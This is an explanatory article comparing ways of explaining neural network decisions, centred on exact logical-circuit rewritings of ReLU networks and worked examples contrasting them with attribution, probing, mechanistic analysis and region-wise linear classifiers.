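# Logical circuits compared with other ways of explaining neural network decisions

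## What counts as explaining a network's decision?

A neural network classifier is a program that labels an input by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. When it turns down a loan application or recommends surgery for a patient, someone will want to know why. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) connects that question to the assignment of blame and responsibility in law. The program's behaviour depends on numbers, often millions of them, that a training procedure set, and a person who reads them one by one learns almost nothing about why it refused a particular loan.

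Researchers have developed methods that explain a network's decision with a logical formula, a list of scores, a reading taken from inside the network, or a map of its working parts. All four are called explanations, but a correct explanation of one kind can leave the others undetermined.

### Classifiers, neurons and Boolean functions

In a feedforward network the connections run from the inputs to the output without loops. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the values that reach it by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. One formula describes a whole layer:

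$$h^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right), \qquad h^{(0)} = x$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h^{(l)}$ lists the activations of layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are the layer's weights and biases, and $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. A step unit has $\sigma(z) = 1$ if $z \ge 0$ and $0$ otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) has $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$.

The last layer of a two-label classifier often leaves out $\sigma$ and produces a single score $N(x)$. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) assigns the label True when $N(x) \ge 0$ and False otherwise. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the label changes.

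A Boolean function takes one or more true/false values, written 1 and 0, and returns another. AND returns 1 if all its inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR (exclusive or) if exactly one of two inputs is. A step unit with 0/1 inputs is itself a Boolean function, whatever its weights. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a neuron with inputs $A$, $B$ and $C$ outputs 1 exactly when $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$. If $C$ is 0, $A$ or $B$ alone is enough to reach the threshold, but if $C$ is 1, both are needed. The neuron therefore follows a short rule: (not $C$ and ($A$ or $B$)) or ($A$ and $B$ and $C$).

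A single step unit cannot compute XOR, because it would need $b < 0$, $w_1 + b \ge 0$, $w_2 + b \ge 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$. Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + b \ge -b > 0$, which contradicts the last. XOR therefore needs at least one hidden layer, which makes it a popular test case for methods for explaining what hidden neurons do.

### The decision function and the mechanism

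A network's decision function is its map from inputs to labels, regardless of how the network computes it. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats every classifier as such a function. In its medical example, a naive Bayes classifier takes three yes/no test results, calculates the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers yes if the probability is at least 0.90. A decision graph follows a branch for each test result, without any arithmetic. The two give the same answer on all eight combinations of results, so they have the same decision function even though their mechanisms differ.

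Neural networks allow the same separation, and in the simplest ones it is a line of algebra. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers and no $\sigma$ at all, so that the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

The output stays the same for every input, while the hidden activations change from $W_1 x$ to $Q W_1 x$. For a task in which the network places items in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that keep the outputs correct while the hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant. Networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different functions.

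Testing a network from the outside cannot always reveal its mechanism, however many trials are run. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a network with loops and a feedforward chain that respond to each input with exactly the same output probabilities at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording one interior unit can do so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Training also produces different mechanisms for the same behavior. He and colleagues examined 30 networks that track the parity of a binary sequence, all with 100% accuracy, and looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the running parity. At their threshold of 0.9, that set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

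Someone who has only the decision function can thus prove a lot about which inputs lead to which labels, but nothing about which neurons determined those labels.

### One decision or the whole function

An explanation also needs a stated domain, the set of inputs over which it is supposed to hold. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates the network well over the region of inputs relevant to the task, and a local explanation as one that does so within a ball of some radius around a single input.

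A hypothetical loan classifier shows how much the scope of an explanation matters. It has three Boolean inputs: $I$ (income above a threshold), $D$ (a low debt-to-income ratio) and $A$ (age over forty). It approves a loan exactly when $I$ AND $D$ is true. It refuses an applicant with low income and a low debt-to-income ratio, and the low income alone explains this one refusal, because nobody with low income gets a loan.

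Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, whose own example has the same three features, put a number on this. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a subset $K$ of its features, the local relevance of $K$ is

$$\Pr_{z}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_K = x_K\right]$$

which is the probability that a random applicant $z$ who matches $x$ on the features in $K$ gets the same label. For the refused applicant, income has local relevance 1. A minimal set of input values with relevance 1, when every input is possible, is a sufficient reason for the decision.

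Global relevance is the average of this number over applicants $x$. Suppose all eight combinations are equally likely. Half the applicants have low income, which alone determines their decision, so the number is 1 for them. Among the other half, approval depends on debt, and two random applicants get the same decision only half the time, so the number is 0.5. The average is 0.75. Income therefore fully explains a low-income applicant's refusal but is a mediocre explanation of the classifier as a whole. Reaching a global relevance of 1 requires both income and debt.

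### Two meanings of "circuit"

Two research traditions use the word "circuit" for different objects. A logical circuit is an AND/OR combination of true/false conditions on the input that gives the same label as the network for every input in a stated domain. It is a second description of the decision function, and its gates need not correspond to neurons. Snyder and Vishwanath write that the circuit they construct "does not structurally resemble the network architecture".

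In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define a mechanistic circuit as a subgraph of the network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. They require a full mechanistic explanation to identify both the algorithm and where in the network it runs. Their example is a vision system that recognises rectangles. Some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part combines four right angles with an AND.

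A mechanistic explanation may also contain logic gates, such as an AND, so it is easy to confuse with a logical circuit. But each gate in a mechanistic explanation has to correspond to activations that someone can find and alter, while the gates of a logical circuit only have to match the labels.

### Four approaches

A researcher builds a logical circuit by turning the network's weights and a domain into a formula about the input. For ReLU networks, Snyder and Vishwanath's method produces a formula whose basic conditions, called atoms, are linear inequalities.

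Feature attribution takes a network, one input and usually a baseline for comparison, and gives each input feature an attribution score. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes SHAP, a widely used method of this type, as computing each feature's contribution to the difference between the actual prediction and the average baseline prediction.

In probing, a researcher first chooses a property, such as whether the applicant is over forty, then collects its value for many inputs, along with the activations of some layer on those inputs. The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from the activations. The result is the probe and its accuracy on new inputs.

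Mechanistic circuit analysis starts with a behaviour and the network's components. The researcher overwrites activations with a fixed value (ablation) or with values from a different input (patching), and sees how the output changes. The result is a subgraph, usually with a proposal about what each part computes.

### Five kinds of claim

Behind these outputs stand five different claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
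|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The formula and the network give the same label on every input in the domain | One input in the domain on which they differ |
| Sufficiency | These input values fix the label, whatever the other inputs are | One input with the same values and a different label |
| Contribution | This input moved the output by so much, relative to a stated baseline | A different number from the same calculation |
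| Decodability | A probe of a stated type can read this property from these activations | Failure of every probe of that type on fresh inputs |
| Mechanism | These components produced the output, in this way | An intervention whose effect the account rules out |

Equivalence and sufficiency concern only the decision function. Both are claims about every input in a domain, so one counterexample refutes them and a proof is possible in principle. Contribution usually concerns the score $N(x)$, which carries more information than the label. The last two rows concern the network's internals.

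The difference between those last two has received the most attention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that an observer can decode from information that later computations use. They also distinguish showing that a component matters to a behaviour, which an ablation can do, from showing what the component computes. A full claim about a mechanism requires both.

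*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer scale for claims about properties in a network's activations. Its six levels range from the mere presence of a property to an account that predicts the results of new interventions. The two lowest levels correspond to decodability and the two highest to mechanism. The paper warns that the levels do not form a chain in which each implies the next. The same is true of the five claims in the table.

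### One loan rule, two networks

Two small ReLU networks implement the loan rule above. The pass network has a hidden neuron that switches on when both conditions hold:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(I + D - 1), \qquad N = h - 0.5$$

The shortfall network has a hidden neuron that counts the missing conditions:

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - I - D), \qquad N = 0.5 - g$$

Each network also has an age neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A)$, with an outgoing weight of zero.

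| Income $I$ | Low debt $D$ | Pass network: $h$ | Pass network: score | Shortfall network: $g$ | Shortfall network: score | Label in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | refuse |

The formula $I$ AND $D$ is equivalent to both networks on all eight inputs. The simpler formula $I$ is equivalent to them on applicants with low debt, but it is wrong about anyone with high income and high debt. A bank that checked it only on low-debt applicants would miss these errors.

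For an applicant with low income and high debt, the low income is sufficient for refusal. Yet raising the income to 1 leaves the pass network's score at −0.5, so by that measure income contributed nothing. In the shortfall network, the same change raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, although the applicant still gets no loan. Income's measured contribution therefore differs between the two networks, even though they give every applicant the same label.

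The number also depends on the baseline. When the baseline is the average over all applicants, each equally likely, SHAP assigns income −0.125 in the pass network and −0.5 in the shortfall network. The failure is reversed for an approved applicant. Lowering the income reduces the output of either network by a full point, so income contributed a lot, but high income is not sufficient for approval.

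A probe can decode age perfectly for every applicant by reading the age neuron and applying a threshold of 0.5. Concluding from this that the bank's network discriminates by age would be a mistake, because the neuron's outgoing weight is zero and changing its value cannot alter a score. A zero weight is an artificially simple case, but Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which trained language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

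Finally, suppose an auditor ablates the income-and-debt neuron, setting it to zero, for an applicant with low income and low debt. In the shortfall network, the score rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the refusal becomes an approval. In the pass network, the score stays at −0.5 and the loan is still refused, because $h$ was already zero and the bias of −0.5 was enough to refuse it. An active hidden neuron therefore produced the refusal in the shortfall network but not in the pass network. The auditor could not work out which network the bank was running from any list of decisions, because both networks make the same ones.

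## How is a ReLU network rewritten as an exact logical circuit?

The formula $I$ AND $D$ for the two loan networks came from inspecting a table of scores, which is easy with three Boolean inputs. A network with real-valued inputs has no finite table, so its formula has to come from the weights. Snyder and Vishwanath worked out how to derive one from any fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Their method treats each ReLU as either on or off.

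### Turning neurons into maxima and minima

Write $R$ for ReLU and $z$ for the sum that reaches a neuron. Then

$$R(z) = \max(0, z) = \max_{\mu \in \{0,1\}} \mu z$$

The neuron is on and outputs $z$ when $\mu$ is 1, and it is off and outputs 0 when $\mu$ is 0. If $z = 3$, the possible outputs are 3 and 0, so choosing the larger turns the neuron on. If $z = -2$, they are −2 and 0, so choosing the larger turns it off.

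A positive outgoing weight leaves the maximum as it is. A negative weight turns it into a minimum, because the larger of two numbers becomes the smaller when both change sign:

$$-R(z) = \min_{\tau \in \{0,1\}} (-\tau z)$$

The loan networks have one neuron of each kind. The neuron in the pass network raises the score and the neuron in the shortfall network lowers it, so the two scores are

$$N_{\text{pass}} = \max(-0.5,\; I + D - 1.5), \qquad N_{\text{shortfall}} = \min(0.5,\; I + D - 1.5)$$

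A maximum is at least 0 when at least one of its entries is, and a minimum is at least 0 when all of its entries are. The pass network therefore approves a loan when $-0.5 \ge 0$ OR $I + D \ge 1.5$, and the shortfall network approves it when $0.5 \ge 0$ AND $I + D \ge 1.5$. The constant conditions have no effect, so both formulas reduce to the single atom $I + D \ge 1.5$, which on 0/1 inputs means $I$ AND $D$. The two networks therefore have the same circuit, even though an auditor could tell their mechanisms apart by ablation.

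The same steps work for any network with one hidden layer. Let $z_i(x)$ be the sum that reaches hidden neuron $i$, and split its outgoing weight into a positive part $w_i^+ = \max(0, w_i)$ and a negative part $w_i^- = \max(0, -w_i)$. Then

$$N(x) = \max_{\mu}\min_{\tau} P(\mu,\tau,x), \qquad P(\mu,\tau,x) = b + \sum_i w_i^+ \mu_i z_i(x) - \sum_i w_i^- \tau_i z_i(x)$$

where $\mu$ and $\tau$ range over all lists of zeros and ones with one entry per hidden neuron. Snyder and Vishwanath call $P$ the net operand. Once $\mu$ and $\tau$ are fixed, no ReLU is left in it, and $P$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

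The passage to logic is almost a matter of definition. "The maximum over $\mu$ of the minimum over $\tau$ is at least 0" means that some $\mu$ exists for which every $\tau$ gives at least 0. "Some" is an OR and "every" is an AND, so

$$N(x) \ge 0 \iff \bigvee_{\mu}\bigwedge_{\tau}\left[P(\mu,\tau,x) \ge 0\right]$$

with $\bigvee$ for OR and $\bigwedge$ for AND. Each expression in square brackets is a linear inequality in the inputs, and these inequalities are the atoms of the circuit. The max-min formula still has the exact score in it. The logical formula has only the label.

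### Deeper networks and Theorem 1

In a deeper network a neuron can act on the score through several later neurons, some of which raise it and some of which lower it. A neuron that suppresses another neuron that in turn lowers the score ends up raising the score. The net operand keeps track of this by exchanging $\mu$ and $\tau$ at every negative weight. Start with $P^{(1)}(x) = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$, and for each following layer set

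$$P^{(l+1)}(\mu,\tau,x) = b^{(l+1)} + W_+^{(l+1)}\mu^{l}\,P^{(l)}(\mu,\tau,x) - W_-^{(l+1)}\tau^{l}\,P^{(l)}(\tau,\mu,x)$$

$W_+$ and $W_-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight matrix, and $\mu^l$ and $\tau^l$ are lists of on/off values for layer $l$ that multiply $P^{(l)}$ entry by entry. In the last term, $\mu$ and $\tau$ are swapped.

Theorem 1 is the result for $L$ hidden layers. With $P$ for the net operand of the whole network,

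$$N(x) = \max_{\mu^L}\min_{\tau^L}\cdots\max_{\mu^1}\min_{\tau^1} P(\mu,\tau,x)$$

$$N(x) \ge 0 \iff \bigvee_{\mu^L}\bigwedge_{\tau^L}\cdots\bigvee_{\mu^1}\bigwedge_{\tau^1}\left[P(\mu,\tau,x)\ge 0\right]$$

To see why it holds, we fix an input and all the choices for the later layers, and multiply $P$ out. Because of the exchange, every term with $\mu^1$ has a plus sign and every term with $\tau^1$ has a minus sign. Turning on exactly the first-layer neurons that receive a positive sum is therefore the best choice for both the maximum and the minimum, so both lists equal the actual state of the first layer. Substituting that state leaves the true first-layer activations in the formula, and the same argument then applies to each later layer in turn. After the last layer, both $\mu$ and $\tau$ equal the network state, the list of which neurons are on or off for this input, and $P$ equals $N(x)$.

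Mathematicians already knew that a formula of this kind must exist. Ovchinnikov proved in 2002 that every piecewise-linear function on a convex domain is a maximum of minima of its linear pieces, and *Lattice theory and algebraic models for deep convolutional learning* (2026) uses that theorem to derive such a formula for ReLU networks. Applying the theorem requires finding the linear pieces first, whereas Snyder and Vishwanath's formula can be written directly from the weights.

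It is also impractically long. With $n$ hidden neurons there are $2^n$ lists $\mu$ and $2^n$ lists $\tau$, so there are up to $4^n$ atoms, or about a million for ten neurons. Many are duplicates. With one hidden layer and one output, at most $2^n$ are distinct, because each neuron has a single outgoing weight, which has only one sign. But the number still grows exponentially, and most of the atoms correspond to on/off combinations that no input produces.

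### Theorem 2 and the boundary states

The label only changes at the decision boundary, so a circuit for the label should need only the network states that occur there. Let $\Sigma_0$ be the set of boundary states, the states that occur both for some input with $N(x) \ge 0$ and for some input with $N(x) \le 0$. By Theorem 2, a circuit over these states is enough:

$$N(x) \ge 0 \iff \bigvee_{\mu \in \Sigma_0}\bigwedge_{\tau \in \Sigma_0}\left[P(\mu,\tau,x)\ge 0\right]$$

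Snyder and Vishwanath state the theorem with interleaved layers, as in Theorem 1, but their proof also covers this flatter version. In the flatter version, the number of atoms is at most the square of the number of boundary states.

For one hidden layer, there is a short argument for why the other states can be dropped. Let $x$ be an input with a positive score, and let $\tau$ be the boundary state that makes $P$ smallest at $x$. This $\tau$ is the same for every $\mu$, because with one hidden layer the $\mu$ terms and the $\tau$ terms are added together. The state $\tau$ occurs at some point $y$ on the decision boundary. Let $\mu$ be the network state just after the straight line from $y$ to $x$ crosses the boundary for the last time. Apart from ties, $\mu$ is also a boundary state.

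The function $P(\mu,\tau,\cdot)$ is linear along the line. At $y$ the actual state is $\tau$, and a different list in the first argument can only lower the value, so $P$ is at most $N(y) = 0$. Just after the last crossing the actual state is $\mu$, and a different list in the second argument can only raise the value, so $P$ is at least $N$, which is positive. Because $P$ has risen from 0 or below to a positive value, it keeps rising and is positive at $x$. Every other boundary state in the second argument gives a value at least as large, so the whole AND for this $\mu$ is true. A symmetric argument shows that every AND fails when the score is negative. For deeper networks the $\mu$ and $\tau$ terms no longer separate, and Snyder and Vishwanath use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about when one linear inequality follows from others.

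The smaller circuit does not preserve the score. Changing OR and AND back to maximum and minimum, while still using only boundary states, gives a number that has the same sign as $N(x)$ but may have the wrong value. Snyder and Vishwanath checked this on a trained network with two inputs. With all the network states that occur, the formula reproduced the score to within machine precision. With only the boundary states, its values deviated from the score, but the signs still agreed everywhere.

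The saving can be large. Their nine-layer network, trained on a moderately complicated set of points in the plane, had 622 network states, of which only 6 were boundary states, so its formula needs at most 36 atoms. On the most complicated of their three datasets, the same architecture had 2,884 states and 144 boundary states, so the formula could have more than 20,000 atoms, which is too long for a person to read in practice.

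The theorem requires both labels to occur, because a network that gives every input the same label has no boundary states and its formula is empty. A more serious limitation is that the boundary states have to be found. Snyder and Vishwanath laid a grid over a bounded part of the input space, recorded the network state at each grid point, and kept the states that occurred with both labels. This method can miss a state if its region is thin enough to fall between grid points, and the theorem guarantees only the circuit built from all the boundary states. They describe finding these states efficiently from the weights as an open problem.

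### Network A: three atoms, or two

A small example makes the construction concrete. Network A has three inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$A(x) = R(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + R(x_3 - x_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Both outgoing weights are positive, so there are no minima and no ANDs. The four settings of the two neurons give four candidate atoms.

| $R(x_1+x_2-1)$ | $R(x_3-x_1)$ | Net operand | Atom |
|---|---|---|---|
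| off | off | $-0.5$ | never true |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$ |
| off | on | $x_3 - x_1 - 0.5$ | $x_3 - x_1 \ge 0.5$ |
| on | on | $x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$ | $x_2 + x_3 \ge 1.5$ |

When both neurons are off the score is −0.5 whatever the input, so that state never occurs on the True side and is not a boundary state. Each of the other three occurs on both sides. The circuit is

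$$[x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5]\ \text{OR}\ [x_3 - x_1 \ge 0.5]\ \text{OR}\ [x_2 + x_3 \ge 1.5]$$

For example, $A(x)$ is $-0.5$ at the input $(0.5, 0, 0)$, but the largest of the three remaining net operands is $-1$. The exact score is not preserved, but the label is right because both values are negative.

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the atoms become $x_1$ AND $x_2$, $x_3$ AND NOT $x_1$, and $x_2$ AND $x_3$. The third is then redundant, because when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, the first atom is true if $x_1$ is 1 and the second is true if $x_1$ is 0. The remaining two atoms form a selector that outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ otherwise.

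The atom that was redundant on 0/1 inputs is necessary on real inputs. At $(0.5, 0.8, 0.8)$, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is only 1.3 and the difference $x_3 - x_1$ is only 0.3, so the other two atoms are false. But $x_2 + x_3$ is 1.6, so this atom is true, and the network's score is $0.3 + 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.1$, which gives the label True. If a grid search missed the state with both neurons on, the resulting circuit would mislabel this point.

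Here too, whether a formula is exact depends on which inputs are allowed. The two-atom formula is exact on 0/1 inputs but wrong on real ones. Snyder and Vishwanath's theorems cover all real inputs, which is the strongest form of exactness and allows the least simplification.

The domain also matters during the construction. On the eight 0/1 inputs, each state of network A that occurs has only one label, False when both neurons are off and True when one is on. Searching for boundary states among those eight inputs alone would find none and produce an empty formula. The states have to come from the real space around the 0/1 inputs, even if we only care about the 0/1 inputs.

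### Network B: the same function, another circuit

Network B has a hidden neuron with a negative outgoing weight:

$$B(x) = R(x_3) + R(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1) - R(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The two neurons with positive weights contribute a maximum, which becomes an OR over their settings. The neuron with the negative weight contributes a minimum, which becomes an AND over its two settings. An input gets the label True if both inequalities hold in at least one row of the following table.

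| $R(x_3)$ | $R(x_1+x_2-x_3-1)$ | Negative neuron off | Negative neuron on | Both, on 0/1 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-0.5 \ge 0$ | $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \le 0.5$ | never true |
| on | off | $x_3 \ge 0.5$ | $x_1 - x_2 \le 0.5$ | $x_3$ AND (NOT $x_1$ OR $x_2$) |
| off | on | $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 \ge 1.5$ | $x_2 - x_3 \ge 0.25$ | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND NOT $x_3$ |
| on | on | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$ | $2x_2 - x_3 \ge 0.5$ | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ |

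The row with $x_3$ AND (NOT $x_1$ OR $x_2$) shows most clearly what the negative weight does. If the negative neuron were off, the output would be True whenever $x_3 \ge 0.5$. When it is on, the $x_3$ terms cancel and the condition becomes $x_1 - x_2 \le 0.5$, which on 0/1 inputs fails only when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. The negative neuron thus adds an exception to the rule "True if $x_3$", which appears in the circuit as an AND.

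On 0/1 inputs, then, the circuit of network B is

$$[x_3\ \text{AND}\ (\text{NOT}\ x_1\ \text{OR}\ x_2)]\ \text{OR}\ [x_1\ \text{AND}\ x_2\ \text{AND NOT}\ x_3]\ \text{OR}\ [x_1\ \text{AND}\ x_2]$$

This circuit looks different from network A's. The truth table lists which parts of each circuit are true for each input.

| $x_1 x_2 x_3$ | True in A's circuit | True in B's circuit | Score in both | Label |
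|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | none | −0.5 | False |
| 001 | $x_3$ AND NOT $x_1$ | $x_3$ AND (NOT $x_1$ OR $x_2$) | 0.5 | True |
| 010 | none | none | −0.5 | False |
| 011 | $x_3$ AND NOT $x_1$; $x_2$ AND $x_3$ | $x_3$ AND (NOT $x_1$ OR $x_2$) | 0.5 | True |
| 100 | none | none | −0.5 | False |
| 101 | none | none | −0.5 | False |
| 110 | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND NOT $x_3$; $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0.5 | True |
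| 111 | $x_1$ AND $x_2$; $x_2$ AND $x_3$ | $x_3$ AND (NOT $x_1$ OR $x_2$); $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0.5 | True |

Both networks compute the selector, with the same labels and scores on every row. The conversion still gives two different circuits because it works from the weights, which differ. A person who reads "$x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND NOT $x_3$" in B's circuit learns something about how this network was converted into a formula, but nothing about the Boolean function beyond what "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" already shows.

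Boolean algebra turns B's circuit into A's. Dropping the redundant bracket and multiplying out the one with the inner OR gives ($x_3$ AND NOT $x_1$) OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) OR ($x_1$ AND $x_2$), which is A's circuit. The loan networks, by contrast, had different mechanisms but the same circuit. So it is unsafe to infer different behaviour from different circuits, or a shared mechanism from a shared circuit.

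The simplification again depends on the domain. The bracket $x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND NOT $x_3$ comes from a pair of inequalities that is redundant as long as all the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Outside that range, the pair can be needed. At $(1, 0, -1)$, for example, network B has a score of 0.5, and those two inequalities are the only pair that holds. The two networks also have the same decision function on the eight 0/1 inputs but not on the whole cube around them. At $(0.5, 0.5, 0.6)$, network A has a score of −0.4 and network B has a score of 0.1.

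### One linear classifier per region

A ReLU network can also be rewritten exactly as a list of regions with one linear classifier for each, which is in some respects simpler. The OpenBox method, from *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), starts from a single input and its network state, meaning which neurons are on and which are off. With the state fixed, every ReLU either passes its value along or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear classifier. All inputs with the same state share that classifier, and they form a convex region because each neuron's being on or off amounts to a linear inequality in the input.

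For network A the list has four entries.

| Region | Score inside the region |
|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_3 \le x_1$ | $-0.5$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_3 \le x_1$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_3 > x_1$ | $x_3 - x_1 - 0.5$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_3 > x_1$ | $x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$ |

The scores are the same net operands as before, but the left-hand column is new. Each OpenBox classifier applies only inside its own region, so a reader has to find the right region before using it. The circuit needs no such column because taking the maximum selects the right score. This makes it easy to read off a condition that is sufficient for a label across the whole domain. For example, if $x_2 + x_3 \ge 1.5$, network A gives the label True whatever $x_1$ is. To establish this from the OpenBox list, a reader has to check that the condition also implies a positive score in the other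 regions.

OpenBox is better suited to explaining a single decision. It gives the actual score for any input, with one weight per feature, and it explains a False label as easily as a True one. In network A's circuit, a False label means that all three atoms failed, so the reader has to check all three. When the inputs are images, the weights can also be displayed as an image. Chu and colleagues trained small networks to tell ankle boots from bags, and in the region with the most pictures, the weights highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag. Inputs in the same region also get identical explanations. For about half of the test images they sampled, the image and its nearest neighbour had exactly the same weights.

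A full explanation includes both the weights, which explain the score within the region, and the region's inequalities, which explain why those weights apply. There can be as many inequalities as hidden neurons. Chu and colleagues remove those that don't affect the region's shape and present the rest alongside the weights.

As with Theorem 1, the full list can be exponentially long, with up to $2^n$ regions for $n$ ReLU neurons. OpenBox records only the network states that it meets in the training data, and adds further regions when new inputs fall into them. For a network with 22 hidden neurons and about four million possible states, Chu and colleagues recorded 266. For two image classifiers with ten hidden neurons each, they recorded 78 and 23 states out of a possible 1,024. The linear classifier for each recorded region is exact there, but the list fully describes the network only on the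 regions that the data reached. Complete lists are possible for small networks. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) surveys algorithms that start in one region and move on to its neighbours until none are left.

### Regions that never touch the boundary

Many entries in such a list are useless to someone who only wants to know the label. If the decision boundary does not pass through a region, every input in it has the same label, so the details of its linear classifier don't matter. Network A has such a region, where the score is −0.5 throughout.

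A region need not meet the decision boundary. The walls between regions are where a hidden neuron switches on or off, and a network can have a great many of them. The decision boundary is the surface where the score is zero. It bends where it crosses a wall, but walls that lie entirely on one side of it do not affect its shape. In Snyder and Vishwanath's trained networks, extra layers mostly added walls that ran parallel to the boundary instead of crossing it.

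In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) counted how many regions the boundary passes through. They wrote the network as the difference between two convex piecewise-linear functions, each a maximum of linear functions, and computed exactly where the two are equal. The score is linear within a region, so each region contains at most one flat piece of the boundary, and counting the pieces gives the number of regions crossed. Their networks had two inputs and two hidden layers, and the counts are averages over ten training runs.

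| Task and hidden layers | Stage | Boundary pieces | All regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of points, 10 + 10 neurons | before training | 29 | 290 |
| Clusters of points, 10 + 10 neurons | after training | 43 | 190 |
| Two spirals, 30 + 30 neurons | before training | 90 | 2,432 |
| Two spirals, 30 + 30 neurons | after training | 377 | 1,915 |

After ordinary training, the boundary passed through roughly one region in five. By Theorem 2, the circuit can leave out the other four fifths, while a complete OpenBox list would include them all. These are tiny networks trained on two-dimensional data, and the fraction could be quite different for other networks or data. In both tasks, the total number of regions fell during training while the number of boundary pieces rose, so training did more than remove regions the boundary doesn't cross.

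### A logic that keeps the score

Both rewritings so far get long because they spell out combinations of neurons. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, avoid this by using a different logic. In Łukasiewicz logic a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. NOT $v$ has the value $1 - v$. The AND of $v$ and $w$ has the value $\max(0, v + w - 1)$, and their OR has the value $\min(1, v + w)$. These operations are already very close to ReLU neurons, and network A fits them perfectly. For inputs between 0 and 1,

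$$A(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \text{the truth value of } (x_1\ \text{AND}\ x_2)\ \text{OR}\ (x_3\ \text{AND NOT}\ x_1)$$

Network A outputs True when this formula has a value of at least 0.5, and the formula preserves the network's score as well as its label. At $(0.5, 0.8, 0.8)$, each AND has the value 0.3 and the whole formula has the value 0.6, so this point doesn't need the extra atom it needed in the ordinary circuit.

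Plain Łukasiewicz formulas can only express piecewise-linear functions with whole-number coefficients, and most networks don't compute such functions. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) starts with networks whose weights and biases are integers, then extends its results to rational and real ones. Preto and Finger handle fractions with extra variables and side conditions that force each variable to have the right value. Their earlier method went through the list of regions and took exponential time. Their new method follows the network's architecture, with a formula for each neuron and conditions that pass its value to the next layer. Its running time and the size of the result are both polynomial.

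This formula is shorter because it does not compose the neurons. Getting a condition on the inputs alone requires eliminating the extra variables, which can bring the combinations back. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may be unable to interpret large formulas of this kind, and they see a more immediate use for them in formal verification, where a program processes the formulas.

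## What did the logical circuits of trained networks reveal?

Theorem 2 guarantees a circuit for any ReLU network that gives both labels, but the circuit may be too long to read. Snyder and Vishwanath looked at how long and readable the circuits of trained networks are, first with points in the plane and then with images of handwritten digits.

### Nine networks in the plane

Snyder and Vishwanath trained networks with three, six and nine hidden layers on three artificial datasets. Apart from shifting and scaling, each dataset contains the one before it, so any classifier that fits a harder dataset also fits the easier ones. A straight line separates the two classes in the simplest dataset. The table gives the number of boundary states in each trained network, out of all the states the grid search found.

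| Hidden layers | Parameters | Simplest data | Middle data | Hardest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107 | 1 of 36 | 10 of 121 | 38 of 247 |
| 6 | 517 | 2 of 80 | 8 of 166 | 19 of 507 |
| 9 | 1,743 | 2 of 167 | 6 of 622 | 144 of 2,884 |

On the simplest data, even the nine-layer network almost always became a linear or very nearly linear classifier. It learned a more complicated boundary only when the researchers added noisy points to the training set.

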